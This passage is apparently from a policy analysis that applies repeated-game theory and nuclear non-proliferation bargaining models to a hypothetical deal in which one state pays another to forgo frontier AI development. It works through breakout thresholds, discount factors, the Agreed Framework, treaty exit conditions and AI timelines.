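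The basic condition leaves out ℓ, the loss a player takes by cooperating with someone who defects. This loss does not affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium, because in a cooperative equilibrium the other side cooperates. But a player who is unsure whether the partner will cooperate has to take it into account, and in the pooled data people cooperate less when ℓ is larger.

The even-odds test adds ℓ to the temptation, so the threshold becomes

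δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(g + ℓ + s).

In the table of predicted cooperation, ℓ is also half the stake, so this second threshold is exactly 0.5, the point where experienced players divide evenly. The match is closer than one should generally expect. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when conditions are well past the point where it survives this kind of doubt.

In the AI deal, a recipient that refrains while the provider withholds gets 0 instead of 3, so its ℓ is 3 and its threshold rises from 0.67 to 7/9, or about 0.78. A provider that supplies a secretly developing state gets −5 instead of 0. It gains 3 a year from the deal and could keep 5 by withholding, so its threshold rises from 0.625 to 10/13, or about 0.77. Two states with a δ of 0.7 could sustain the deal if they trusted each other to begin it, but if each thought the other was only as likely as not to begin,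 each would do better to stay out.

This suggests that lowering ℓ could also help a deal succeed. If the recipient could cut its ℓ from 3 to 1 by mothballing its data centres in the first year instead of dismantling them, its second threshold would fall to about 0.71, with the benefit and the one-shot gain unchanged. The provider could likewise lower its ℓ by starting with small deliveries.

Governments could also talk before starting, an advantage the students lacked. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Charness in which players usually coordinated on the better outcome of a related game when one of them could send a message first. A signed treaty could serve the same purpose, although a state that planned to break out would also sign it.

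### Repetition in models of a race between the United States and China

Two papers from RAND, an American research organisation, reach different conclusions about how repetition affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that could substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, possible preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes competition worse. The two countries might have reason to cooperate on non-proliferation only when the model includes cumulative dangers, such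 as misuse, loss of control over AI systems and the spread of the technology.

That finding about repetition is surprising given the folk theorem. If the same prisoner's dilemma repeated without a known end, mutual sabotage would remain an equilibrium, but patient rivals could also sustain cooperation. Repetition can make matters worse only if another factor is present, such as an advantage that carries over from one round to the next or an expectation that the rival will play the hostile equilibrium.

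Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find more room for cooperation. They argue that the standard theorem misses a central feature of the race, which is that AGI arrives once and ends the game. In their model, each country chooses every round between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one, and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. The first country to reach AGI gets a larger prize than the second, and if either was going fast, both suffer the same damage. The chance that the race continues for another round serves as δ.

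Under grim trigger, a country that speeds up improves its odds of winning this round and may earn more for a round. It then faces a race in which ordinary returns are lower and the shared damage is certain to come eventually. Invented numbers show how much the expected date matters:

- In each round before AGI, each country earns 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone earns 4.
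- Winning is worth 100 more than coming second, and a country that races alone wins three times out of four.
- The shared damage is 10.

If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, speeding up brings an expected gain of 4.3 and a loss of 19, so cooperation holds. If the chance is 50 per cent, the gain is 13.5 and the loss 11, and both countries race.

In both RAND models, the players are rivals who might both build AGI, and neither compensates the other for holding back. In an exchange of benefits for restraint, only the recipient holds back, which changes the punishment for a violation. A country that responds by racing increases a danger it shares, whereas a provider that withholds benefits saves the resources it would have spent on them. The provider can also offer more benefits if the recipient's stake is too small, while two rivals in a pause cannot change the returns from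 slower development. However, rivals can agree to the same pace as an obvious set of equal terms, while a provider and a recipient have to negotiate the size of the benefits, and patience gives both reason to hold out for better terms.

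## Breakout that brings a lasting advantage

In the basic case, the gain from breaking out lasts only one year. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, is expensive to build and brings no advantage until it is finished, but its owner can then demand better terms from other states for decades, with or without benefits from a provider. If frontier AI gave a state that kind of power, the threat to stop benefits would be much weaker, and a more patient state could be more likely to break out.

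### The reversed threshold

Suppose breaking out costs the recipient k once and then yields w in every later year, even without benefits. The cost k is net of anything gained in the first year, so it replaces the one-shot gain g. A recipient that complies gets b/(1 − δ). One that breaks out gets b − k this year and w from next year on. Compliance pays if

b/(1 − δ) ≥ b − k + δw/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

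k ≥ δ(w − b)/(1 − δ).

The right side is the present value of what the state would earn after a breakout over and above the benefits it gave up. If w is no larger than b, there is nothing to gain and the state complies at any discount factor. If w is larger than b, collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≤ k/(k + w − b).

This threshold is an upper limit on δ for compliance. With b = 5 and the invented values w = 7 and k = 10, it is 10/12, or about 0.83. At δ = 0.8, complying is worth 25 and breaking out is worth 5 − 10 + 28 = 23, so the state complies. At δ = 0.9, complying is worth 50 and breaking out is worth 5 − 10 + 63 = 58, so the state breaks out, even though its δ is well above the 0.67 that the basic condition requires. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, takes 0.9 to 0.99 as the plausible yearly range in a model of nuclear programmes. In this example, every state in that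 range would break out.

The more patient a state is, the more weight it gives to later outcomes. Patience therefore discourages breakout in the basic case, where the gain comes before the loss, but encourages it here, where the loss comes first. If breakout brings a gain both early and late, or a loss both early and late, patience doesn't affect the state's choice.

| | Later years are worse than the deal | Later years are better than the deal |
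| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout brings a gain in the first year | Complies if patient enough | Never complies |
| Breakout brings a cost in the first year | Always complies | Complies if impatient enough |

Solving for the benefit gives b ≥ w − k(1 − δ)/δ, so b must be at least about 5.9 when δ = 0.9. Each year, the provider has to give at least what the breakout would earn that year, minus a year's interest on the cost of building.

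Some recipients might be able to choose between a quick breakout (with the original g = 4 and a = 3) and a slow one (with k = 10 and w = 7), in which case the benefit has to deter both.

| δ | Least that deters the quick breakout | Least that deters the slow breakout | Least that deters both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
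| 0.95 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A benefit of 5 deters breakout only if the recipient's discount factor, δ, lies between 0.67 and 0.83. The required benefit is smallest for a moderately patient recipient, with a δ of about 0.78.

The provider would still accept the deal in this example, since at δ = 0.9 it would give up to 7.2. But as both states become more patient, the least the recipient will accept rises towards w and the most the provider will give rises towards h. Very patient states can therefore make a deal only if restraint is worth more to the provider than the lasting advantage is worth to the recipient.

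### Concessions in exchange for not building

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, applies this kind of reasoning to nuclear weapons. A rising state could build them, and a declining state would lose bargaining power if it did. The two bargain repeatedly with no fixed end, and building is costly. The model has three main cases:

- The declining state would rather fight a preventive war than let the weapons appear. The rising state expects this and does not build, so it gets no concessions.
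- Building costs more than the extra power is worth. The rising state does not build, and again gets no concessions.
- Neither of these holds. The declining state immediately offers concessions in line with the value of the programme, and the rising state accepts.

Spaniel did not expect the third result. He began the project in 2009 to show why a nuclear deal with Iran had to fail, according to the acknowledgments in *Bargaining over the Bomb*, the book that contains the model. He reasoned that strong states make concessions only to power, which a state without the weapon does not yet have.

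A simple version of the third case shows why the deal can work. Suppose two states divide disputed benefits worth 10 a year. The recipient can insist on 3 while unarmed and on 7 once armed, building costs 10, and δ is 0.9 for both. Without concessions the recipient would build, because an extra 4 a year from next year on is worth 36. If the provider raises the recipient's share to 5.9, the recipient is just willing to refrain. The provider then keeps 4.1 a year, compared with 3 if it faced an armed recipient. It gains the extra 1.1 because the recipient avoids the cost of building.

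The recipient could take the concessions and build anyway, but the concessions already give it most of what the weapon would win. Building would cost 10 and raise its share from 5.9 to 7, which is not worth it at δ = 0.9. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) gives the same two reasons for restraint: better terms in every period and no cost of building. If the provider stopped making concessions, it would save 2.9 that year but lose 1.1 every year once the recipient had built, a loss worth 10 after discounting.

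This deal works only if building is fairly expensive. If building is very cheap, the recipient demands almost as much as an armed state would get, so the provider has little reason to pay. In the example, the provider would rather pay than face an armed recipient only if the cost of building, k, is at least 3.6. Once k exceeds 36, the recipient no longer wants to build at all.

| Cost of building | Outcome | Present value to the recipient | Present value to the provider |
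| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | No concessions, and the recipient builds | 63 | 34 |
| 4 | The provider concedes a share of 6.6 | 65.6 | 34.4 |
| 10 | The provider concedes a share of 5.9 | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| 40 | No concessions, and the recipient refrains | 30 | 70 |

Raising the cost from 3 to 4 helps both sides because it makes a deal possible. Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk at Stanford, made this point about the non-proliferation regime, arguing that rising states sometimes benefit from rules that raise the cost of building their own nuclear weapons. Once a deal is possible, however, each further increase in the cost weakens the recipient's bargaining position.

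A weapon can also be so powerful that the recipient gains nothing from being able to build it. Suppose a preventive war would be worth 4 a year to the provider, after its costs. If the weapon would leave the provider with only 3, the provider would go to war to prevent it, so the recipient does not build and gets only its original 3. If the weapon would raise the recipient's share only to 5.5, the provider would keep 4.5 and would not attack. The recipient could then obtain about 4.4.

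### Why states build anyway

Spaniel's talk gives two main reasons why states build nuclear weapons even if such deals are available. One is that a state may expect to lose the ability to build them later. Its rival would like to promise permanent concessions, but both know the rival would stop making them once the state could no longer build. A state that accepts an AI deal faces the same problem if it cannot restart its project quickly.

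Spaniel's book uses the origins of the Cold War to illustrate a related problem. The United States, exhausted by the Second World War, could not at first credibly threaten the Soviet Union with preventive war, but might have been able to later. The Soviet Union therefore had a period in which it could safely build a nuclear weapon, and if it waited, it risked losing both the weapon and any claim to concessions.

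Libya had a milder form of the problem. Duck of Minerva counted it among the successes in 2012, along with South Korea and Australia. But according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*, Libya was frustrated by late 2004, a year after it agreed to give up its programme. The security assurances and weapons it expected had not arrived, and the United States was slow to lift sanctions. A state that has handed over its equipment has little leverage to make the provider deliver faster.

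The second explanation is uncertainty. Suppose the provider in the example thinks building is equally likely to cost the recipient 10 or 20. A share of 5.9 would deter the recipient in either case and leave the provider with 41.1 in present value. A share of 4.8 would deter the recipient only if its cost was 20. That lower offer is worth 52.2 to the provider if it works and 32.2 if the recipient builds, an average of 42.2. The provider therefore does slightly better on average by making the lower offer and accepting an even chance of a breakout. It would be less willing to take that gamble if a breakout also endangered third parties it cared about.

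Inspections can make a provider more willing to pay. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) compares two games in which a strong state does not know how badly a weaker one wants nuclear weapons. The strong state can see whether the weaker one has armed in only one of the games, and it is more willing to pay in that game because it runs less risk of wasting the money. Benson and Wen also find that leaving others unsure whether it has armed gives the weaker state no more power to extract payments than it would have under inspections.

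### Early deals and late deals

In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe find that deals over a nuclear programme are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. A late deal needs a harsher threat than an early one, immediate conflict instead of sanctions, and must still offer the state more. In between, the programme may be too advanced for sanctions to deter the state but not advanced enough to make a threat of attack believable.

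In their theory, a deal also requires that destructive conflict would follow without one. Coe's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the model written with Bas, explains why. The provider will not give more than peace is worth to it, and the recipient will not accept less than the weapon would bring. A deal can leave both at least as well off only if something of value would be destroyed without it, and in that model only war destroys value. In Spaniel's model, the money spent on building the weapon is also a loss, so a deal is possible even when there is no danger of war. Which model fits better depends largely on whether a weapons programme costs a significant amount relative to the power it brings.

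In the earlier model, a state's programme advances by chance through two stages, and the other state sees its progress only some of the time. Without a deal, the first state keeps investing and the other watches. The watching state attacks if it discovers that the programme has reached the second stage, or if it has gone so long without news that it fears this has happened. It may therefore start a war over a programme that never got past the first stage. Sometimes the programme succeeds before anyone expects it to, which is how Coe interprets the Soviet bomb of 1949.

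Once both sides know the programme is in its second stage, a deal has to meet two conditions. The threat to attack must be credible, and it must outweigh the temptation to cheat. Coe writes the second condition as

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × C ≥ λ × S.

λ is the chance that a year of cheating produces a weapon, τ is the chance that the other state detects the cheating, C is the combined yearly cost of war, and S is how far the weapon would shift the balance of power. C and S are both measured as shares of what is in dispute. In an invented example, λ = 0.2, τ = 0.5, δ = 0.9, and C = 0.1, split equally between the two states. The stronger state would win nine wars in ten before the weapon existed. The deal works if S is between about 0.18 and 0.30. If S is smaller, the stronger state would tolerate the weapon, so its threat is not credible. If S is larger, the temptation to cheat is too great. If inspectors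 caught only a fifth of cheating, no value of S would meet both conditions.

This makes the effects of some familiar policies hard to predict. Slowing a programme reduces the temptation to cheat, but it can also leave the stronger state not worried enough to threaten war. Coe finds that, of the measures the thesis considers, only better intelligence helps in every case.

The prospect of a late deal can raise the benefit needed for an early one. Suppose a lasting breakout takes two years and costs 5 in each, δ is 0.9, and the weapon then yields 7 a year. After the first year only 5 remains to be spent, so a late deal has to provide at least 6.4 a year. If the provider would never offer a late deal, an early deal would need to provide only about 5.5 a year, assuming the recipient earned 3 in the year it finished building. If the recipient knows that a late deal will be available, it needs about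 5.9 a year not to start building, because a year's investment would get it the better terms. If it expected an attack at the second stage, it might need no benefit.

The provider has trouble ruling out the late offer, because once the programme has advanced, a late deal is better for the provider than a war. Coe suggests that a concern for reputation could help. A state that gives better terms to one cheater shows every other recipient that cheating can win better terms, so it may be willing to fight to protect its other agreements. This incentive would be stronger for a provider with many recipients than for a provider with one.

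A chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment (2018) places a state's best bargaining position, the "Goldilocks zone", at the point when the state can first produce the material for a bomb. Further progress strengthens the threat but makes a promise to stop harder to believe. This seems to conflict with Bas and Coe's account, in which late deals give the state more. The two are compatible if a more advanced state needs larger benefits to stop but finds fewer providers who trust it to do so.

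### How well the evidence supports these theories

Bas and Coe tested their predictions against the history of deals over nuclear programmes and found support for them. This is encouraging, but the sample is small because few states have ever had such programmes. In a thesis, Coe criticises studies that enlarge the sample by counting every country in every year as a separate case, because each year's events depend heavily on earlier ones. Coe also argues that chance advances, and when rivals learn of them, explain much of the variation over time and at least some of the variation between countries. In a companion paper, Bas and Coe report evidence that is consistent with their model and contradicts earlier studies.

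Spaniel's statistical test uses disputes between states, which provide a much larger sample. If the ability to build a weapon wins concessions, a country should be less inclined to resist when a more capable state starts a dispute with it. Spaniel examines how nuclear proficiency relates to whether the target of a dispute reciprocates, and reports evidence that proficiency does win concessions. *Introducing ν-CLEAR* (Smith and Spaniel, 2020) describes a way to infer proficiency statistically from several observable signs, without assuming that each sign is equally informative.

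The test is indirect. Countries that could build a bomb also tend to have strong industries and well-equipped armies, and those advantages are hard to separate completely from the ability to build one. Backing down in one dispute is also different from agreeing to provide benefits every year in exchange for restraint. Spaniel's case studies are closer to the bargain itself. They cover Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine after the Soviet collapse, Egypt and the Camp David Accords, and the American allies South Korea, Australia and Japan.

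Scholars also disagree about how large w is for nuclear weapons. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* argues that they are unusually poor tools for forcing others to change their behaviour. Threats made for this purpose work best when a state could seize what it wants and would suffer little for carrying out the threat, and nuclear weapons do badly on both counts. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of this debate neglect the fact that states choose when to make nuclear threats, so the threats on record are not a fair sample. If w is small, modest benefits are enough to persuade a state to forgo the weapons. But a weapon that cannot win concessions may still protect a government from invasion, and some governments would value that more.

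### The Agreed Framework

In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium programme, centred on Yongbyon. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. Such reactors are less suited to making bomb material. Until the first reactor was finished, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

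In Bas and Coe's terms, this was a late deal. North Korea already had a working reactor, a reprocessing plant and spent fuel with enough plutonium for several bombs, so the remaining k was small and the benefit had to be close to w. Late deals also require a threat of the kind the United States had considered that June, when it weighed bombing Yongbyon.

The agreement postponed dismantling until the new reactors were being completed. North Korea therefore kept the ability to restart, which gave the United States a reason to keep delivering but also kept k low. Most of the benefit was in the reactors, which were years away and ran late. Contractors poured the first concrete only in August 2002. By then North Korea had begun a secret enrichment programme, which Miller notes followed repeated American delays.

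The United States confronted North Korea about enrichment that October, and the oil shipments stopped after November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Two explanations fit these events. North Korea may have received so much less than promised that b was too small. If so, prompt deliveries might have saved the deal. Alternatively, w may have exceeded any benefit on offer. In that case, a ruling family that expected to stay in power for decades would have been a poor partner because it was patient. The plutonium freeze lasted about eight years under inspection, and the cheating took place where inspectors were not looking. That counts against the idea that North Korea was always ready to break out openly, but it does not settle which explanation is right.

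### Whether an AI advantage would last

Frontier AI might permanently change bargaining power if a state could use it to design weapons, break into other countries' computer systems or speed up its own research, so that each success made the next one easier. But a model can fall behind within a year if others keep improving theirs, whereas a bomb built in 1945 would still destroy a city. A state that wanted to stay ahead would have to keep paying for chips and training, so w has to be net of that spending.

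Suppose the advantage over ordinary open development, w − a, shrinks each year to a fraction ρ of what it was the year before. Its present value is δ(w − a)/(1 − δρ). Against it, the state has to set the cost of building and the lost stake, so compliance pays if

k + δs/(1 − δ) ≥ δ(w − a)/(1 − δρ).

With a = 3, b = 5, w = 7, k = 10 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 28. If the advantage never fades, the right side is 36 and the state breaks out. If it fades by more than about 3 per cent a year, the state complies. If it halves every year, the right side is 6.5, and the state would comply even if building were free.

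The most patient states are the hardest to deter only if the advantage never fades. If it fades, its total value stays limited as δ approaches 1, while the lost benefits add up without limit. If the advantage fades by 2 per cent a year, the state in the example breaks out when δ is between roughly 0.87 and 0.97 and complies when δ is lower or higher.

An advantage could also grow if AI sped up AI research. At δ = 0.9, if it grew by more than about 11 per cent a year indefinitely, its present value would be unlimited and no fixed benefit could match it. A provider that keeps developing AI can overtake a secret project. If the provider has paused too, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires of the United States and China, a violator's model stays ahead for longer.

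Much of what a state gains from a nuclear weapon comes at other states' expense, so its rival has a matching reason to pay for restraint. By contrast, a country that built frontier AI might earn most of its w by making its own economy more productive, with little harm to the provider. In that case w could exceed h, and no payment would satisfy two patient states. A provider that mainly feared accidents or misuse would still value restraint highly, however the recipient planned to use the technology.

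The timing of an offer could matter as much for AI as it did for nuclear weapons. A country without large data centres still has to spend most of k, so a fairly small benefit may deter it. Once it has bought the chips and trained staff, less of k remains to be spent, and deterring it takes a larger benefit. But a provider that pays extra to states with half-finished projects gives every other state a reason to start one.

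## What makes up a state's discount factor

The examples so far have simply assumed a discount factor. No government publishes its own, but δ depends on three things that are easier to estimate:

- r, the yearly rate at which the state discounts the future out of impatience
- μ, the yearly chance that the deal ends for reasons unrelated to compliance, such as a change of government
- L, the number of years between a breakout and the loss of benefits

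### The longest delay that still deters

In the basic case, the provider responds after one year. If it instead responds after L years, the recipient gains g a year until then and loses the stake, s, every year afterwards.

A payoff t years away counts for e^(−(r+μ)t) of the same payoff today, where e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that if the deal ends for other reasons, the recipient is in the same position whether or not it cheated. Summing over time, the gain from breaking out is

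g(1 − e^(−(r+μ)L))/(r + μ),

and the loss is

s × e^(−(r+μ)L)/(r + μ).

Compliance pays if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling r + μ and collecting terms gives

e^(−(r+μ)L) ≥ g/(g + s).

The right side is the threshold from the basic condition, so the left side is the discount factor: δ = e^(−(r+μ)L). Taking logarithms gives the longest delay that still deters a breakout:

L ≤ ln(1 + s/g)/(r + μ).

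In the invented example, with s = 2 and g = 4, the logarithm is about 0.41. The provider has about four years to respond if r + μ is 0.1, but less than ten months if it is 0.5. The table gives this limit in years for three values of the yearly gain.

| r + μ | g = 2 | g = 4 | g = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 23.1 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
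| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Responding twice as fast helps as much as halving r + μ. Doubling the stake helps less, since at g = 4 it lengthens the permitted delay by only about 70 per cent.

If detection has the same chance of happening every month, the average delay can be slightly longer, up to s/(g(r + μ)), because a chance of early detection deters the recipient more than an equal chance of late detection encourages it. This limit is five years when r + μ = 0.1 and one year when r + μ = 0.5.

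### How patient governments are

The discount rates that governments publish for their own spending decisions are low. For 2026, the US budget office set rates of 1.1 per cent above inflation for three-year projects and 2 per cent for thirty-year ones (OMB, 2026), but these apply only to narrow tasks such as choosing between leasing and buying. OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* requires US agencies to use both 3 and 7 per cent for the costs and benefits of regulations. The UK cut its main rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent in November 2026 (University of York, 2026).

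Borrowing costs are similar. The US government was paying about 2.9 per cent above inflation on ten-year debt on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). Before adjusting for inflation, ten-year yields in late November were 3.3 per cent in Germany, 4.9 per cent in the United States and 5.2 per cent in the UK, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026).

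If nothing else could end the deal, an r of 3 per cent would allow the provider 13.5 years to respond, and 7 per cent would allow almost six. Neither rate would threaten the deal in the example. A poorer recipient might be less patient. If it had to pay 15 per cent above inflation to borrow, the limit would be 2.7 years. Part of that rate would reflect lenders' doubts about repayment, but the full rate is still what the government would pay to have money sooner.

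Official rates can also include some termination risk, so adding a separate μ may count that risk twice. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, broke down the UK's old 3.5 per cent rate into 0.5 points for preferring the present, 2 points for expected growth and 1 point for catastrophic risk, which included the risk that a project would become obsolete. They recommended keeping the 1 point but justifying it differently, as a premium for projects that pay off mainly when the economy does well. Without that premium, their rate is 2 per cent.

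The growth term matters for AI because people who expect to be much richer later place less value on extra income then. Freeman and Groom multiply expected growth by 1.25. If a country expected advanced AI to bring growth of 10 per cent a year, the growth and time-preference terms alone would put r at 13 per cent, and the provider would have about three years to respond. Freeman and Groom advise against using a standard rate for projects large enough to change a country's growth, and an agreement to forgo frontier AI could be one.

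The weight a state officially gives to the future can change with its government, as it did in the United States between 2023 and 2025, although the country's interests hardly changed. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced the 3 and 7 per cent discount rates for regulations with a uniform 2 per cent, and President Trump later ordered the change revoked, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also withdrew the 2023 guidance on public spending and restored the 1992 version.

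### Leaders with shorter horizons

The person who decides on a breakout may care about the future less than official guidance recommends. A leader who loses office no longer enjoys the benefits of the deal, and a successor faces the consequences of breaking it.

Suppose a leader cares only about the years in office and expects to lose office at a rate of n a year. The rate in the formula becomes r + μ + n. If the leader expects to last two more years on average, n is 0.5, and with r at 3 per cent the permitted delay falls to about nine months. Two years is not an extreme assumption, since the UK government's website dates the Starmer government from 2024 to 2026. One short government does not show how long leaders usually last, but a recipient's leader could plausibly expect to leave office before a slow provider reacted.

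A fixed term works differently, because deterrence requires a faster response as the term runs out. Suppose a president has T years left, cannot run again and does not discount payoffs within the term. Breaking out raises the president's payoff by 4 a year for the L years before the response, then lowers it by 2 a year for the remaining T − L. The president therefore gains from breaking out only if L is more than T/3. A response within 16 months is enough to deter a president with four years left, but it has to come within four months if only one year is left.

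This probably overstates the danger, because leaders also care about their parties, their reputations and their countries. A leader also can't easily take credit for a secret project, and so may get little of g before the project becomes public. If breakout is expensive at first and brings a lasting advantage later, a leader with a short horizon has less reason to attempt it, because a successor would get the advantage. But the officials who would run the project might stay for decades and press for it under every leader. The effect of turnover therefore depends on who controls the decision, as it does when the provider directs its punishment at a leader.

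Turnover in the provider's government increases μ. Suppose the other party has an even chance of winning each four-yearly election and, if it wins, an even chance of cancelling the deal. The deal then survives each election with probability 0.75, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.07. If r is 3 per cent, r + μ is about 0.1, and the provider has about four years to respond. More than two thirds of the discounting then comes from politics in the provider's country, which the recipient can do little about.

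### Ways a deal can end without a violation

The terms of the agreement also affect μ. Finke considers when NATO members and China should relax or end a limit on the computing power used to train AI, and surveys how eight earlier treaties handled the same question. None of the treaties defined what would count as achieving its purpose and allow it to end entirely. They mostly specified how a dissatisfied state could leave.

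Treaty histories give widely varying estimates of μ. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and many other parties do not recognise that withdrawal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2002, which is one exit in 30 years, or about 3 per cent a year. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, notice from a single state ended the treaty for everyone, and Japan eventually gave notice. When a treaty has this rule, each additional party increases the risk for all the others.

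Finke grades possible exit conditions on several criteria, including accuracy (the restrictions end when the danger has passed) and verifiability (everyone can tell whether the condition has been met). The last column of the table applies the conditions to a deal with benefits.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Effect on the recipient's incentives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Little to lose near the end, unless renewal is likely |
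| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Either side could end the deal at any time |
| Enough progress in AI safety and preparedness | High | Medium | The end date is uncertain at first but may become predictable |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | High | A new incident prolongs the deal |
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low μ on paper, but a dissatisfied state can leave only by violating the deal |

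When conditions depend on incidents, Finke points out, someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause an incident on purpose. In a deal with benefits, a recipient that earned more from the deal than from developing frontier AI would have a motive to do this.

A treaty with no exit clause can still end, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state cite an unforeseen change of circumstances if the change removes an essential basis for its consent and radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks this might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the agreement's members. A recipient that saw a neighbour outside the deal build large data centres would therefore have reason to raise its estimate of μ.

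Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any state could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The notice period is based on how quickly an outsider could catch up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

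In the example, deterrence under this schedule depends heavily on the chance of renewal. Suppose the recipient breaks out six months before the five years are up, and inspectors discover it just as the term ends. Ignoring discounting, the recipient gains 4 × 0.5 = 2. If it had complied, a two-year renewal would have been worth 2 × 2 = 4 more than open development. The recipient is therefore deterred only if it thinks renewal is at least as likely as not. If inspectors needed only four months to discover a breakout, a one-in-three chance of renewal would be enough. The second term must also have some prospect of renewal, or the deal would unravel from its known end.

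Finke expects the limit on computing power to rise in several steps, and this would reduce the problem. With each step, the recipient would regain part of what it had forgone, and the provider could reduce the benefits to match. The last step would then matter much less than the sudden end of a full deal.

### When advanced AI might end the deal

A recipient may also expect AI itself to end the deal. If the provider built AI so powerful that the provider no longer needed anyone's restraint, it would have no reason to keep supplying benefits. AI could also end the deal by causing a catastrophe or by changing the economy in a way that made the benefits worthless.

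Suppose a state thinks there is an even chance that this will happen within M years. If the risk is the same every year, μ is (ln 2)/M, or about 0.69/M. The table combines this value of μ with an r of 3 per cent and assumes no other termination risk.

| Even chance of ending within | μ | Longest delay that deters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 7 months |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 13 months |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 2.4 years |
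| 10 years | 0.07 | 4.1 years |
| 25 years | 0.03 | 7.0 years |

Forecasters disagree enough to change the answer. Gan cites forecasts, published in 2026 with the AI Futures Model, of how long AI would take to progress from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The medians range from 9 to 18 months. The 90th percentiles, the times by which the transition is 90 per cent likely to be complete under each forecast, range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

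If the transition had already begun and its completion would end the deal, the medians would imply a μ between 0.46 and 0.92, and the provider would have between five and ten months to respond. Fitting a constant risk to the 90th percentiles instead gives a μ between 0.15 and 0.64, which would give the provider between seven months and 2.3 years. The medians imply higher rates because these forecasts combine a good chance of a fast transition with some chance of a very slow one. If a deal survived the first two years, μ would be lower from then on, since the state would have learned that the transition was not one of the fastest.

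The schedule also depends on policy. In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and the frontier doesn't reach the level of top human experts until 2035. If a recipient believed the two countries would keep to this schedule, its μ would be much lower than in an unrestrained race. A provider can therefore make its threat more effective by slowing its own AI development, without offering more benefits.

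Short timelines weaken the provider's commitment too. Suppose the provider thinks μ is 0.5, its r is 3 per cent and the recipient would need a year to restart its project. The most it would pay for restraint worth 8 a year is then 8 × e^(−0.53), or about 4.7, so it would stop providing a benefit that costs 5. The two governments may also expect different timelines. Deterrence depends on what the recipient believes, and that may change if the provider tells its own voters that superintelligence is two years away.

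So far, the recipient's position when the deal ends has not depended on whether it cheated. But a state that is already developing frontier AI when the decisive advance comes might do better than one that has been refraining. Let Z be the value of that difference. Breaking out then brings an extra μZ a year, both before and after the benefits stop, and the limit becomes

L ≤ ln((g + s)/(g + μZ))/(r + μ).

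If Z is 5 (an invented figure), μ is 0.2 and r is 3 per cent, the permitted delay falls from 21 months to about nine and a half. If Z is 10 or more, μZ is at least as large as the stake, and no response is fast enough. Z may be close to zero for a small state with no realistic chance of reaching the frontier in time, in which case short timelines matter only through μ.

When the end is uncertain rather than fixed, a state always has some future left to protect. With a constant μ of 0.5, a state that complies this year faces the same choice next year, and a fast enough response can always deter it. But a forecast can have nearly the same effect as a fixed end. Suppose everyone is sure that the decisive advance will come within five years and considers every date in that period equally likely. The risk per year is 0.2 at first, 0.5 when two years remain and 1 when one year remains, and it keeps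 rising. In the final weeks no realistic response would be fast enough, and both sides can foresee this from the start. A state avoids this problem if it assigns even a modest probability to a much later date.

### How fast a provider could respond

L includes the time needed to discover the breakout, decide how to respond and stop the benefits. Proposals for AI agreements rarely give a figure for the total, but some give figures for parts of it.

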